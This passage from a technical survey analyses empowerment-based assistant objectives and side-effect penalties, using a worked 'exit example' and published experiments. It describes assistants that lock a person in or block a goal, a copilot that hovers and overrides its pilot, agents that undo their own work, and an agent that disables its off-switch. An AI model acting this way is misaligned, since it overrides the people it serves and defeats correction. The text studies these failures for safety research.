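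Small departures from the formula make the assistant block the person again. If a run stops after ten steps with the person still in the locked room, a leftover term of 0.9¹⁰ · 2, or 0.70 bits, favours locking unless the designer sets the potential at the stopping point to zero. If the count begins after the assistant has acted, the totals are −2.32 with the door open and −2 with it locked, so the assistant locks it.

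The easiest slip is to leave out γ and pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like the natural way to reward an increase in options. The discounted total is then

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The bracket is the person's empowerment summed over all the states visited. Leaving out the −x common to both, the score is 2 bits for the locked door and 0.23 for the open door, the same ratio as the original 20 and 2.32.

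Some designers deliberately break the zero rule. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of a run because they speed up learning more, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) turns rewards such as curiosity into potentials and restores the guarantee by making the potential zero at the last step. For an assistant without a task reward, a non-zero potential at the goal amounts to a stated end value, since the leftover term is then the only difference between policies.

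A proper shaping potential can still affect how an assistant learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates include the potential. Empowerment used this way guides what the assistant tries first, but how much this helps depends on the starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the best achievable total from each cell as the potential. Agents whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

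Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any extra transition reward not of the potential form can change the best policy in some world, unless the designer assumes more about the world or the task. An empowerment bonus that gives the assistant a reason to help has to change which policy is best, so their guarantee cannot apply to it.

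## What published assistants do when the person reaches the goal

In the exit example, an assistant blocks the person if it adds up the person's empowerment over time, controls the way to the goal and models arrival as the end of the person's options. Since 2020, five studies have trained assistants on a person's empowerment, or on a simpler substitute, and measured how well the person did. Most of these assistants beat their baselines, but this is limited evidence against blocking because most of the tests did not meet all three conditions. The clearest case of an assistant preventing a person from completing a task comes from a game that ends when the task succeeds.

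### Freeing a trapped person

The earliest of the five studies is by Du and colleagues (2020). In their grid, a simulated person walks greedily towards a goal cell, and only the assistant can move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant scores a state by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. It assumes the person can step into any free neighbouring cell, but it doesn't know which cell is the goal. The body of the paper treats the look-ahead horizon as a setting to tune and gives no value for it or for the assistant's discount.

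Every trial began with the person trapped, either in a corner by two blocks or in the centre by four. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each starting position, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| Assistant | Corner: arrivals (average steps) | Centre: arrivals (average steps) |
|---|---|---|
| knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
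| guesses between two cells, one of them the goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| guesses between two cells, neither of them the goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| guesses among all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| stand-in for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the methods that often failed look better than they were. The empowerment assistant never kept the person from the goal, but it was slow. Starting from the centre, the person needed two and a half times as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal.

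The design gave the assistant no reason to block the person. Someone walled in by blocks can reach only their own cell, so their empowerment is 0 bits, the same as at an absorbing goal. Moving a block away raises their empowerment and opens a route, so increasing empowerment helps the person from the start. The calculation treats the goal as an ordinary cell, so a person standing on it has as many options as the surrounding blocks and walls allow.

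The last row's stand-in replaces the count of end states with their variance, which is much faster to compute. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, so it can rank two situations in the opposite order from empowerment. In a new calculation, a person who can end up only at position 0 or position 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. A person who can end up at any of the eleven positions from 0 to 10 has 3.46 bits and a variance of 10. Du and colleagues attribute the stand-in's lost trial to this kind of inaccuracy, which occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. At an absorbing goal, variance and empowerment are both zero.

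### The copilot that kept hovering

Du and colleagues also tested the stand-in with people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls. It was not given the location of the landing site, but it stored the player's last 20 inputs. It replaced an input only when it estimated that the input was worse than the best available action by more than a set margin.

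The copilot's reward was the game's reward for landing plus a bonus, which was c times the stand-in for empowerment. The program computed the stand-in from the lander's final positions in ten random runs. Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. They first tested the copilots with simulated pilots. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with a copilot trained only on the game reward, and 30.7% with a copilot that also received the bonus. A pilot that steered sideways but never used the main engine landed in 0%, 2.8% and 10.8% of games, respectively. For a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, the bonus made no real difference (37.3% with it, 38.4% without).

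Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. They landed in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier. They reported more control over the lander too, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

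When c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which sometimes prevented landing. Du and colleagues attribute this to prioritizing stability too much. This is plausible, since a steady lander in open air can move to many positions.

The exit example also predicts hovering. A successful landing ends the game and the bonus, while a lander in the air collects the bonus at every step. Once the copilot values hovering highly enough, any input that brings the lander down falls below its margin, so the copilot controls whether the pilot can land. The copilot can also take over completely without lowering the bonus, which measures where random thrust could take the lander, regardless of who fires the thrusters.

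In the exit example, the threshold for a single reward is about 200c at a discount of 0.99, so it rises from 0.2 at c = 0.001 to 2,000 at c = 10. These values don't apply to the lander game, where the bonus is a variance rather than a number of bits, but the threshold there also rises with c.

Copilots with a high c may hover because they prefer stability or because landing ends their future bonuses. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because hovering keeps the lander stable and also keeps the game going. A version in which each landing puts a new lander in the air would separate them. If the copilots still hovered, the cause would be the preference for stability, and if they let the pilot land, the cause would be the loss of future bonuses.

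### Counting another agent's choices

An assistant needs a model of the world to compute empowerment. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for a substitute that an assistant could learn by watching. Their assistant maximises the discounted sum of a "leader" agent's choice, which they define in three ways:

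- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which equals entropic choice at n = 1 if every action leads to a different state.

Franzmeyer and colleagues mapped all three measures on a small grid, with n = 3 for the first two. The maps looked alike, with high values in open areas and the lowest in a dead end. They also write that, in a deterministic world, entropic choice equals empowerment calculated with the leader's own behaviour instead of the distribution that maximises the information. That quantity is effective empowerment, so it has the same weakness of giving a determined person a score close to zero.

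New calculations on the exit example show that the three measures treat a finished task very differently. Discrete choice is a count without a logarithm, so an absorbing goal scores 1, the locked room 4 and the room with an open door 5. An assistant that sums these counts locks the door on a determined person once its discount exceeds 0.25, compared with 0.139 for empowerment. At a discount of 0.9, the discounted sum is 40 for locking and 14 for opening.

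Entropic choice is zero at the goal, while immediate choice is at its maximum. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader prefers actions in proportion to how good they are. At an absorbing goal all actions are equally good, so the leader picks among them at random, and with five actions the score is log₂ 5. The assumption that different actions lead to different states fails here, which happens to remove the penalty for finishing. A person at the bottom of the pit would also receive the highest score, for the same reason.

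One of their test environments closely resembles the exit example. The leader starts on one side of a door, and an apple worth 1 point lies on the other. The door is open only while the assistant stands on a switch. Unlike the exit, this door leads to more of the grid, and the apple sits in an ordinary cell, so holding the door open adds places that the leader can reach and return from.

In three environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that their assistants performed comparably to ones trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. They also showed cases in which maximising the leader's choice led to suboptimal behaviour.

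### More blocks and a shared kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses neural networks to learn effective empowerment from data. Its method, ESR, trains one network to predict future states from the current state and both agents' actions, and another to predict them without the person's action. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much the person's action affects future states, and the assistant receives this estimate as its reward. The standard discount was 0.9, which corresponds to an average look-ahead of 10 steps.

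The ESR experiments used Du and colleagues' grid with more blocks. With 2 blocks, ESR and their method earned similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. With 5, 7 or 10 blocks, ESR earned much more, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. A network trained to imitate human players took the person's part. The scores are the rewards from the game:

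| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In the Cramped Room, the older method scored 5.1, about a thirteenth of the random assistant's 69 or so, though the paper describes it as no better than random. A merely useless assistant should score about as well as the random one, so a score this low takes a consistent pattern of behaviour that stops the cook from cooking. The published figures don't show what the pattern was, so the cause could have been a penalty for finished dishes or something simpler, such as the assistant standing in the way.

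Finishing a dish in Overcooked does not end the game. The cook starts the next one in the same kitchen, so an ESR assistant would gain nothing by slowing the cook down to keep a dish unfinished. In one Coordination Ring episode, however, the assistant passed up a chance to finish a dish sooner. One pot was nearly full, but the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one there itself. The person's actions had more effect because the assistant followed their lead.

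The paper's comparison of discounts 0 and 0.9 is the only test in the five studies that changes nothing but the assistant's discount. The assistant with the 0.9 discount did clearly better. The comparison doesn't test blocking, since the paper describes no rule that would keep a person at the goal.

### Stopping before the next decision

The writing assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) cannot stop the person from finishing. At each turn, the person chooses whether to accept the assistant's suggestion, reject it or finish the program, and finishing leads to an end state. The method also sets the discount to 0, so it considers only the next piece of text and does not add up empowerment over time.

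Training involved no interaction. The researchers collected 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution attempted by a language model. They cut each solution at a random point and trained the assistant to continue it for as long as the text was predictable. The setting η determines the minimum probability of the whole continuation, which is 80% at η = 0.32 and about 6% at η = 4.

In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer. It could write up to 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn, for at most 50 turns, on 554 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with the predictable-text assistant and with the best of the other assistants, which were untrained or trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

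| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Predictable text | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The method performed best in every pairing, although the gap in the second row is about the size of the standard error. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The gain over the assistant trained on the next 20 tokens averages about 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with the other. No condition had the simulated programmer work alone, so the results can be used to compare the assistants but not to measure how much any of them helps.

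The researchers also used a score that discounts correct programs by how much the programmer had to read and write. A correct program scores 0.999^n, where n is 0.1 times the number of suggested tokens the programmer had to read plus 0.5 times the number of tokens they had to write. A correct program that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing therefore scores about 0.70. This score rewards finishing early, whereas a sum of empowerment would reward finishing late. The predictable-text assistant also led on this score.

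Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help, followed by 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the predictable-text assistant with η = 4, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. 78% of participants said they would enjoy using the predictable-text assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion instead of 12.9. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

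The published results of the human study are good evidence that people like an assistant that stops early. They cover preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not how many people solved their problem.

### Goals that reappear somewhere else

In the 5-by-5 grids of Yang and colleagues, an assistant moves boxes for a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. The user and the bystander are both planning programs that take the shortest route to their goals. When the user reaches a goal, it earns 1 point and the goal moves to another open cell. Episodes last 50 steps, and the assistant maximises the user's estimated empowerment with a three-step look-ahead and a discount of 0.99.

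Yang and colleagues studied harm to the bystander and found it in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander. The range for empowerment was 27% to 56%. They report the user's rewards only as learning curves for selected layouts, so there is no overall completion rate to compare with the earlier studies.

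When Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's score with equal weight, the user's reward fell significantly across 106 layouts, and the bystander's rose. In one of these layouts, the goal did not reappear, and the user had to fetch a key before entering it. An assistant maximising only the user's empowerment still earned the user more reward there than one acting at random. This is a single layout, but it suggests that the assistant's helpfulness did not depend only on goals reappearing.

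This is probably because of how the program estimates empowerment. It measures how much information a person's first move carries about their position three steps later, assuming that all later moves, and everyone else's moves, are random. The estimate tracks positions on the grid, and the published procedure does not hold anyone in place at a goal. The estimate also doesn't depend on what the person actually does, so someone who walks straight to the goal scores as much as someone who wanders.

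This quantity differs enough from ordinary empowerment to reverse the result in the exit example. In a new calculation, it is 0 bits with the door locked, because two random moves leave no information about the first. With the door open, it is about 0.25 bits, because going through the door is permanent. An assistant that adds up these scores opens the door at any discount, and would also open the door to the pit.

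The reversal depends on every place being one step from every other. On a wide grid, where a person can move in four directions or stay put, their first move still affects where they are after three steps, and the same estimate is about 0.71 bits. An assistant on such a grid would lose that amount at every step after the person entered a goal they could not leave.

The bystander's case shows that the assistant could have blocked a goal if doing so had scored higher. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. The score does little to protect the user from being blocked in the same way. From the centre of an empty 5-by-5 grid, a person can reach 21 cells in three steps, and losing one of them lowers ordinary empowerment by only 0.07 bits.

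### Why blocking was rare

The settings of the five studies, side by side, account for most of the results:

| Study | What the assistant maximised | Look-ahead | Assistant's discount | What happens on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid | number of end states, as a logarithm | no value given | no value given | the person stands on an ordinary cell |
| Du and colleagues, lander | landing reward plus spread of positions | no value given | no value given | the game ends |
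| Franzmeyer and colleagues, door grid | the leader's choice | 3 steps, or 1 for immediate choice | a discounted sum | the leader gets an apple in an ordinary cell |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | effective empowerment | random, 10 steps on average | 0.9 | in Overcooked, the next dish |
| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | predictability of the text it writes | the next piece of text | 0 | the person ends the session |
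| Yang and colleagues | estimated influence of the first move | 3 steps | 0.99 | usually a new goal elsewhere |

The goals on these grids were mostly ordinary places, so the person lost nothing by reaching one. Only the lander and the writing assistant had a real end state. The lander's copilot could keep the pilot from reaching it, and sometimes did, but the writing assistant could not keep the person from finishing.

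Random goals also favour empowerment. When any cell can be the goal, a person's average success depends on how much of the grid they can reach, which is roughly what empowerment measures.

Starting positions also contribute. Du and colleagues boxed the person in at the start, and the program that generates Yang and colleagues' layouts also puts boxes next to the user. When the person is trapped, the assistant can raise empowerment only by freeing them. In the exit example, the person can already move around the room at the start, so they have empowerment that could be lost.

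The reappearing goals change what the assistant does in the exit example. With ordinary empowerment, Yang and colleagues' discount of 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, the locked room is worth 79.0 bits. If the person can walk on from the goal to any of the five places, the open door is worth 91.7 bits and the assistant opens it. If the goal is absorbing, the assistant opens the door only for someone who would leave at the 42nd step or later, so it locks in almost everyone.

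### The missing test

None of the experiments described here varies the horizon, the discount or the ending rule and measures how often the person reaches a goal they cannot leave. The comparison of discounts 0 and 0.9 comes closest, but it lacks an absorbing goal. The lander task does end, but Du and colleagues varied only the weight on the bonus. Franzmeyer and colleagues' three measures differ in horizon, but they also differ in what they count, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the horizon.

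Most of the software for such a test exists. Yang and colleagues' program can turn off the reappearing goals and has settings for the number of boxes and the episode length. A researcher would have to add a rule that holds the person in place once they reach the goal. The person should start free, in a room with one gap that the assistant can close with a box. The researcher would test every combination of three ways of treating arrival (the episode stops, the goal state repeats, or a new goal appears), look-aheads of 1, 3 and 10 steps, and discounts of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Adding a condition where the person can leave the goal would show how much of any blocking comes from absorption.

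The main measure would be the share of episodes in which the person reaches the goal, along with the time they take. The baseline should be an assistant that does nothing. Yang and colleagues use one that acts at random, but a random assistant can accidentally block the person, which would make a blocking assistant look less harmful.

If assistants that learned by trial and error never blocked the person, the result would be ambiguous, because they might have failed to discover that closing the gap increases their reward. On a grid this small, a program can compute the best policy exactly, since one person, one assistant and one box on 25 cells have only 13,800 arrangements. Comparing the exact policy with the learned one would show whether an assistant let the person through because doing so maximised its objective or because its training was inadequate.

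Based on the exit example, ordinary empowerment should lead to a closed gap at discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 if the goal is absorbing, under either ending rule. It should lead to an open gap if the discount is 0 or the person can walk on to a new goal. This pattern could change with Yang and colleagues' estimate, because the value of an open gap then depends on how long the effect of a single move lasts.

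## Comparing the loss with what would have happened anyway

A summing assistant locks the exit because a person who has gone home scores zero at every later step. Those zeros lower the assistant's total even if the person would have left without its help. A natural correction is to penalize the assistant only for the difference between what happens and what would have happened anyway. Researchers who study side effects, the unintended damage an agent does while pursuing its task, have built several penalties of this kind. Their usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room.

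At every step the agent receives

r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for its task, s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline, the state the designer chooses for comparison. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β scales the penalty for that departure.

### Measures of change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability R(x; y) is the expected value of γ_rᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs from x to y if it takes the best route, and γ_r is a discount of at most 1. Relative reachability is then

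d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| states y. This penalty is one-sided, because it charges for states that have become harder to reach and ignores states that have become easier to reach. A two-sided penalty uses the absolute difference and charges for both.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a separate paper from the one on POWER, replace target states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Q_i(s, a) is the best discounted total of the i-th auxiliary reward that the agent can still obtain after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

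R(s, a) − β · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

This penalty counts both gains and losses. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and Turner and colleagues normally used 30 of them, though five were enough in one test.

Both measures count the agent's own options, so the agent finishing its task causes the same problem that a person finishing a task causes for empowerment. When Turner and colleagues' agent reaches its goal, the episode ends and every Q_i falls to zero. The fraction becomes 1, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − β, and an agent with β above 1 never finishes.

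The weight therefore has to be chosen carefully. In his thesis, Turner applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, using a single auxiliary reward function. On one task, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects, but in a separate sweep of settings, the largest weights made the agent stop moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight during use to obtain guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. To apply this to an assistant at a door, someone would first have to specify whether the undesirable outcome is a locked door or the person leaving.

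Yang and colleagues measure another person's options, those of the bystander in their grids. J_B(π) is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment when the assistant behaves according to π. Bystander disempowerment is

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

where π_ref is a reference assistant, in their experiments one that acts uniformly at random. A positive D_B means that the assistant disempowers the bystander. They use it to evaluate assistants after training and do not include it in the training reward.

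Under this definition, letting someone out in the exit example counts as harm. Suppose the person paces evenly among the four places when locked in and leaves at once when the door is open. With a discount of 0.9, their effective empowerment is 20 bits in the locked room and zero with the door open, so a reference assistant that opens the door half the time yields 10 bits on average. Opening the door therefore disempowers the person by 10 bits, and locking it scores −10, which counts as empowering them. Yang and colleagues also define a harmful bottleneck closure as one that shrinks the set of states the bystander can reach and lowers the bystander's summed empowerment. Locking the exit shrinks the set but raises the sum, so it does not qualify.

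### Four baselines

The choice of s′ matters as much as the choice of d. Both Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues compare these options:

- **Starting state.** The baseline is the situation before the agent did anything.
- **Inaction.** The baseline is the state that the world would now be in if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. It moves along with the agent.
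- **Stepwise inaction with rollouts.** The agent also simulates what follows from both states if it does nothing from then on.

Rollouts are there to catch delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it falls off and breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline, so a plain stepwise penalty never charges for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore replace the value V of a state with its rollout value

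RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is s itself and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing.

To apply these baselines to assistance, let V be the person's one-step empowerment. The door now has a starting position, and the assistant can change it or leave it alone. The person leaves at the first opportunity, and the assistant's discount is 0.9. These new calculations give the total charge in bits, with β = 1:

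| Baseline | Opening a locked door: losses only | Opening a locked door: any change | Locking an open door: losses only | Locking an open door: any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting state | 18 | 18.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| inaction | 18 | 18.3 | 0.32 | 18.3 |
| stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| stepwise inaction with rollouts | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |

Leaving the door alone incurs no penalty, except when the door is open and the baseline is the starting state. The penalty is then 20.9 bits, because the person walks out and the difference from the starting state counts against the assistant at every later step.

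### When the door starts locked

If the assistant never acts, the person stays in the room with 2 bits of empowerment per step. If it opens the door, the person leaves and has none, so the inaction baseline penalizes the assistant for helping by 2 bits at every step from then on, or 18 bits in total. Opening the door is worthwhile only if the reward r for the person's arrival at the goal exceeds 20β.

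This baseline also encourages an agent to undo its own work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They tested an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so leaving it intact kept adding to the penalty. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An assistant rewarded for unlocking the door could likewise collect its reward and lock the door again before a slow person got through.

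Resetting the baseline at every step removes both problems. Right after the assistant opens the door, the person has 2.32 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 if the assistant had done nothing. The one-sided penalty for this is zero, and the two-sided penalty is 0.32 bits, applied once. There is no penalty when the person walks out at the next step, because they would also have walked out if the assistant had done nothing on that step. Under the one-sided penalty, any positive reward for the person's arrival is enough for the assistant to open the door.

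Rollouts restore the penalty for opening the door. In the simulation from the open door, the person has 2.32 bits once and then nothing, for a rollout value of 0.23. In the simulation from the locked door, the person has 2 bits at every step, for a rollout value of 2. The difference is 1.77 bits, which is 1 − γ times the 17.68 bits by which the summing assistant preferred a locked door. Rollouts therefore put the original objective back into the penalty, along with its break-even point, so a one-sided penalty penalizes opening the door only if the person's chance of leaving at each step exceeds about 0.018.

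Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, nine steps ahead in their tests. Here the penalty is 2 bits, because the person left the room well before that moment in one simulation and is still there in the other.

A designer could leave out rollouts, but the assistant would then open the door to the pit as readily as it would open the way home. The person is still in the room one step after the door opens and falls only later, so only a rollout can penalize the fall. But the rollout applies the same 1.77-bit penalty to the way home.

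*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates another weakness of rollouts. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so it gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. In the exit example, that baseline brings back the 18-bit penalty.

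The advice differs because the intended effect differs. In the shop example the agent should undo a consequence of opening the door, but in the exit example the consequence is the reason for opening it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest relying on the task reward to mark which effects belong to the task. An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal lacks this information.

### When the door starts open

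The starting-state baseline now gives the assistant a reason to block. The loss is 3.2 bits if the assistant locks the door and 20.9 if it leaves the door open, so it locks the door even though it has no other objective. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the dish is not in its way. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt because eating it is irreversible.

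The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the person would have left anyway. The size of the penalty for locking the door still depends on whether the penalty is one-sided. Locking the door lowers the person's empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2 at the start. From the next step on, the locked-in person has 2 bits, while in the baseline they have gone home and have none, so keeping them in counts as a gain of 2 bits per step. A one-sided penalty counts only the initial loss and totals 0.32 bits, while a two-sided penalty also counts the gains and totals 18.3 bits.

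This difference determines whether the penalty can restrain an assistant that also adds up the person's empowerment. Such an assistant gains 17.68 bits by locking the door. A two-sided penalty stops it when β exceeds about 0.96, but a one-sided penalty needs a β of about 55. With the stepwise baseline, both penalties need a β of about 55, because the assistant is penalized only once. With rollouts, the two-sided penalty needs a β of 10, while the one-sided penalty is zero, so no β is large enough.

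Turner and colleagues chose a two-sided penalty because of a closely related case, in which an agent predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. Once switched off, the agent cannot obtain any auxiliary reward, so disabling the switch counts as a gain over the baseline, which a one-sided penalty does not penalise. In their tests, the agent with a one-sided penalty disabled the off-switch, while the agent with the two-sided penalty, the stepwise baseline and rollouts avoided the undesired behaviour in all five test environments. Shutdown and going home are both absorbing states, and a one-sided penalty lets the agent prevent either, although others choose shutdown for the agent and the person at the door chooses to go home.

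A penalty on gains also penalizes improvements. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can impede desirable change more than a penalty on losses does. In the exit example with a stepwise baseline, the penalty for opening a locked door is only 0.32 bits, but an assistant with no other reward would leave the door locked to avoid it.

The penalty for locking is small under empowerment partly because empowerment counts how many places the person can reach, not which ones. Relative reachability compares the places one by one. For the person's five places, with γ_r = 1 and the inaction baseline, it gives a penalty of 0.2 per step for locking the open door, because the goal is no longer reachable, for a total of 2. The penalty for opening a locked door is 0.8 per step after the person leaves, or 7.2 in total. Helping is still penalized more than blocking, but the penalty for blocking is no longer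 close to zero.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for reducing its empowerment might incur no penalty for destroying a vase if it left something equally useful in its place. Similarly, an assistant could lock the way home and open a cupboard that the person can enter but not leave. The person could still reach five places, so a penalty based on empowerment would be zero, even though the person could no longer go home.

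All the inaction baselines also depend on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. Spilling coffee on the seat makes no difference compared with a crash, so the stepwise penalty ignores it. The same problem arises with a door that swings shut unless the assistant holds it. Letting go is the baseline and is not penalized, while a two-sided stepwise penalty is 0.32 bits for every step that the assistant holds the door open for a person still in the room.

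### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues later replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to do other things. They reason that side effects matter because people may want another task done in the same environment afterwards. A broken vase cannot hold flowers. The agent therefore receives, in addition to its task reward,

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

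Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state and has probability F(i). In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal. V_i(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal i from s. The factor D(s) is 1 if s is a terminal state and 1 − γ otherwise.

The weighting follows from treating 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at each step. At a terminal state the task has ended, so the future-task value V counts in full. At any other state, V is weighted by 1 − γ, the chance that the next task begins there. An agent that stays in one non-terminal state forever collects (1 − γ) · V · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = V, the same amount it receives once at a terminal state with the same options. The total is therefore the same whether the designer ends the episode at the goal or lets the goal state repeat, even though the goal's value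 is no longer zero.

The published method rewards the agent's own abilities, as *Be Considerate* (2021) also notes. A new calculation applies it to the person in the exit example, with their five places as the possible goals, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. In the locked room, the person's future-task value is (1 + 3 · 0.9)/5 = 0.74, since they are already in one place and one step from three others. With the door open, the value is 0.92. At the goal it is 0.2, because being there is the only task the person can still do.

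A finished task scores more than zero under this method, but much less than the locked room. An assistant that maximises the basic reward gets 0.74 by locking the door and 0.27 by letting the person leave, so it locks the door. It would open the door only if the designer raised the goal's weight in F from 20% to more than about 46%.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive, meaning that the agent does better by departing from a default course of action even when it has no task. To remove it, they run the default course, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode and use it to filter the future tasks. The agent gets credit for a task only to the extent that a reference agent, starting from the baseline state, could also do it. In a deterministic world V_i(s) becomes the smaller of the two values, V_i(s) and V_i(s′). The results in the exit example are:

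| Door at the start | What the assistant does | Without a baseline | With the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | leaves it open | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| open | locks it | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| locked | leaves it locked | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| locked | opens it | 0.27 | 0.07 |

With the baseline, the assistant no longer locks an open door. In the baseline the person has gone home and can do only one task, being at home, which locking them in the room would prevent. The assistant doesn't open a locked door either. In that case the person can't reach the goal in the baseline, and leaving would make them lose the places they can reach.

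The table reflects a general result by Krakovna and colleagues, who prove that in a deterministic environment no policy earns more future-task reward than the baseline policy. This holds because the filtered value never exceeds the baseline's own value, and following the baseline attains that value at every step. The theorem therefore rules out any reward for helping as well as any reward for interfering. Opening the door lowers the assistant's future-task reward by 0.67β, so the assistant needs a separate reason to open it.

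The proof does not extend directly to a person who leaves with probability p. The actual person might leave at the third step and the simulated one at the tenth, and the comparison would count the difference against the assistant. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a human who knocks over a vase 10% of the time, and conclude that the comparison should use the same random events in both worlds. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

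Their experiments cover the sushi restaurant and three kinds of puzzle. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In Box, the agent has to move a box, and the quickest way to do so leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins, and pushing the boxes against walls saves time. The table shows the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the others) per episode. The exact method computes the values of future tasks in full, and the approximate one estimates them with a small neural network.

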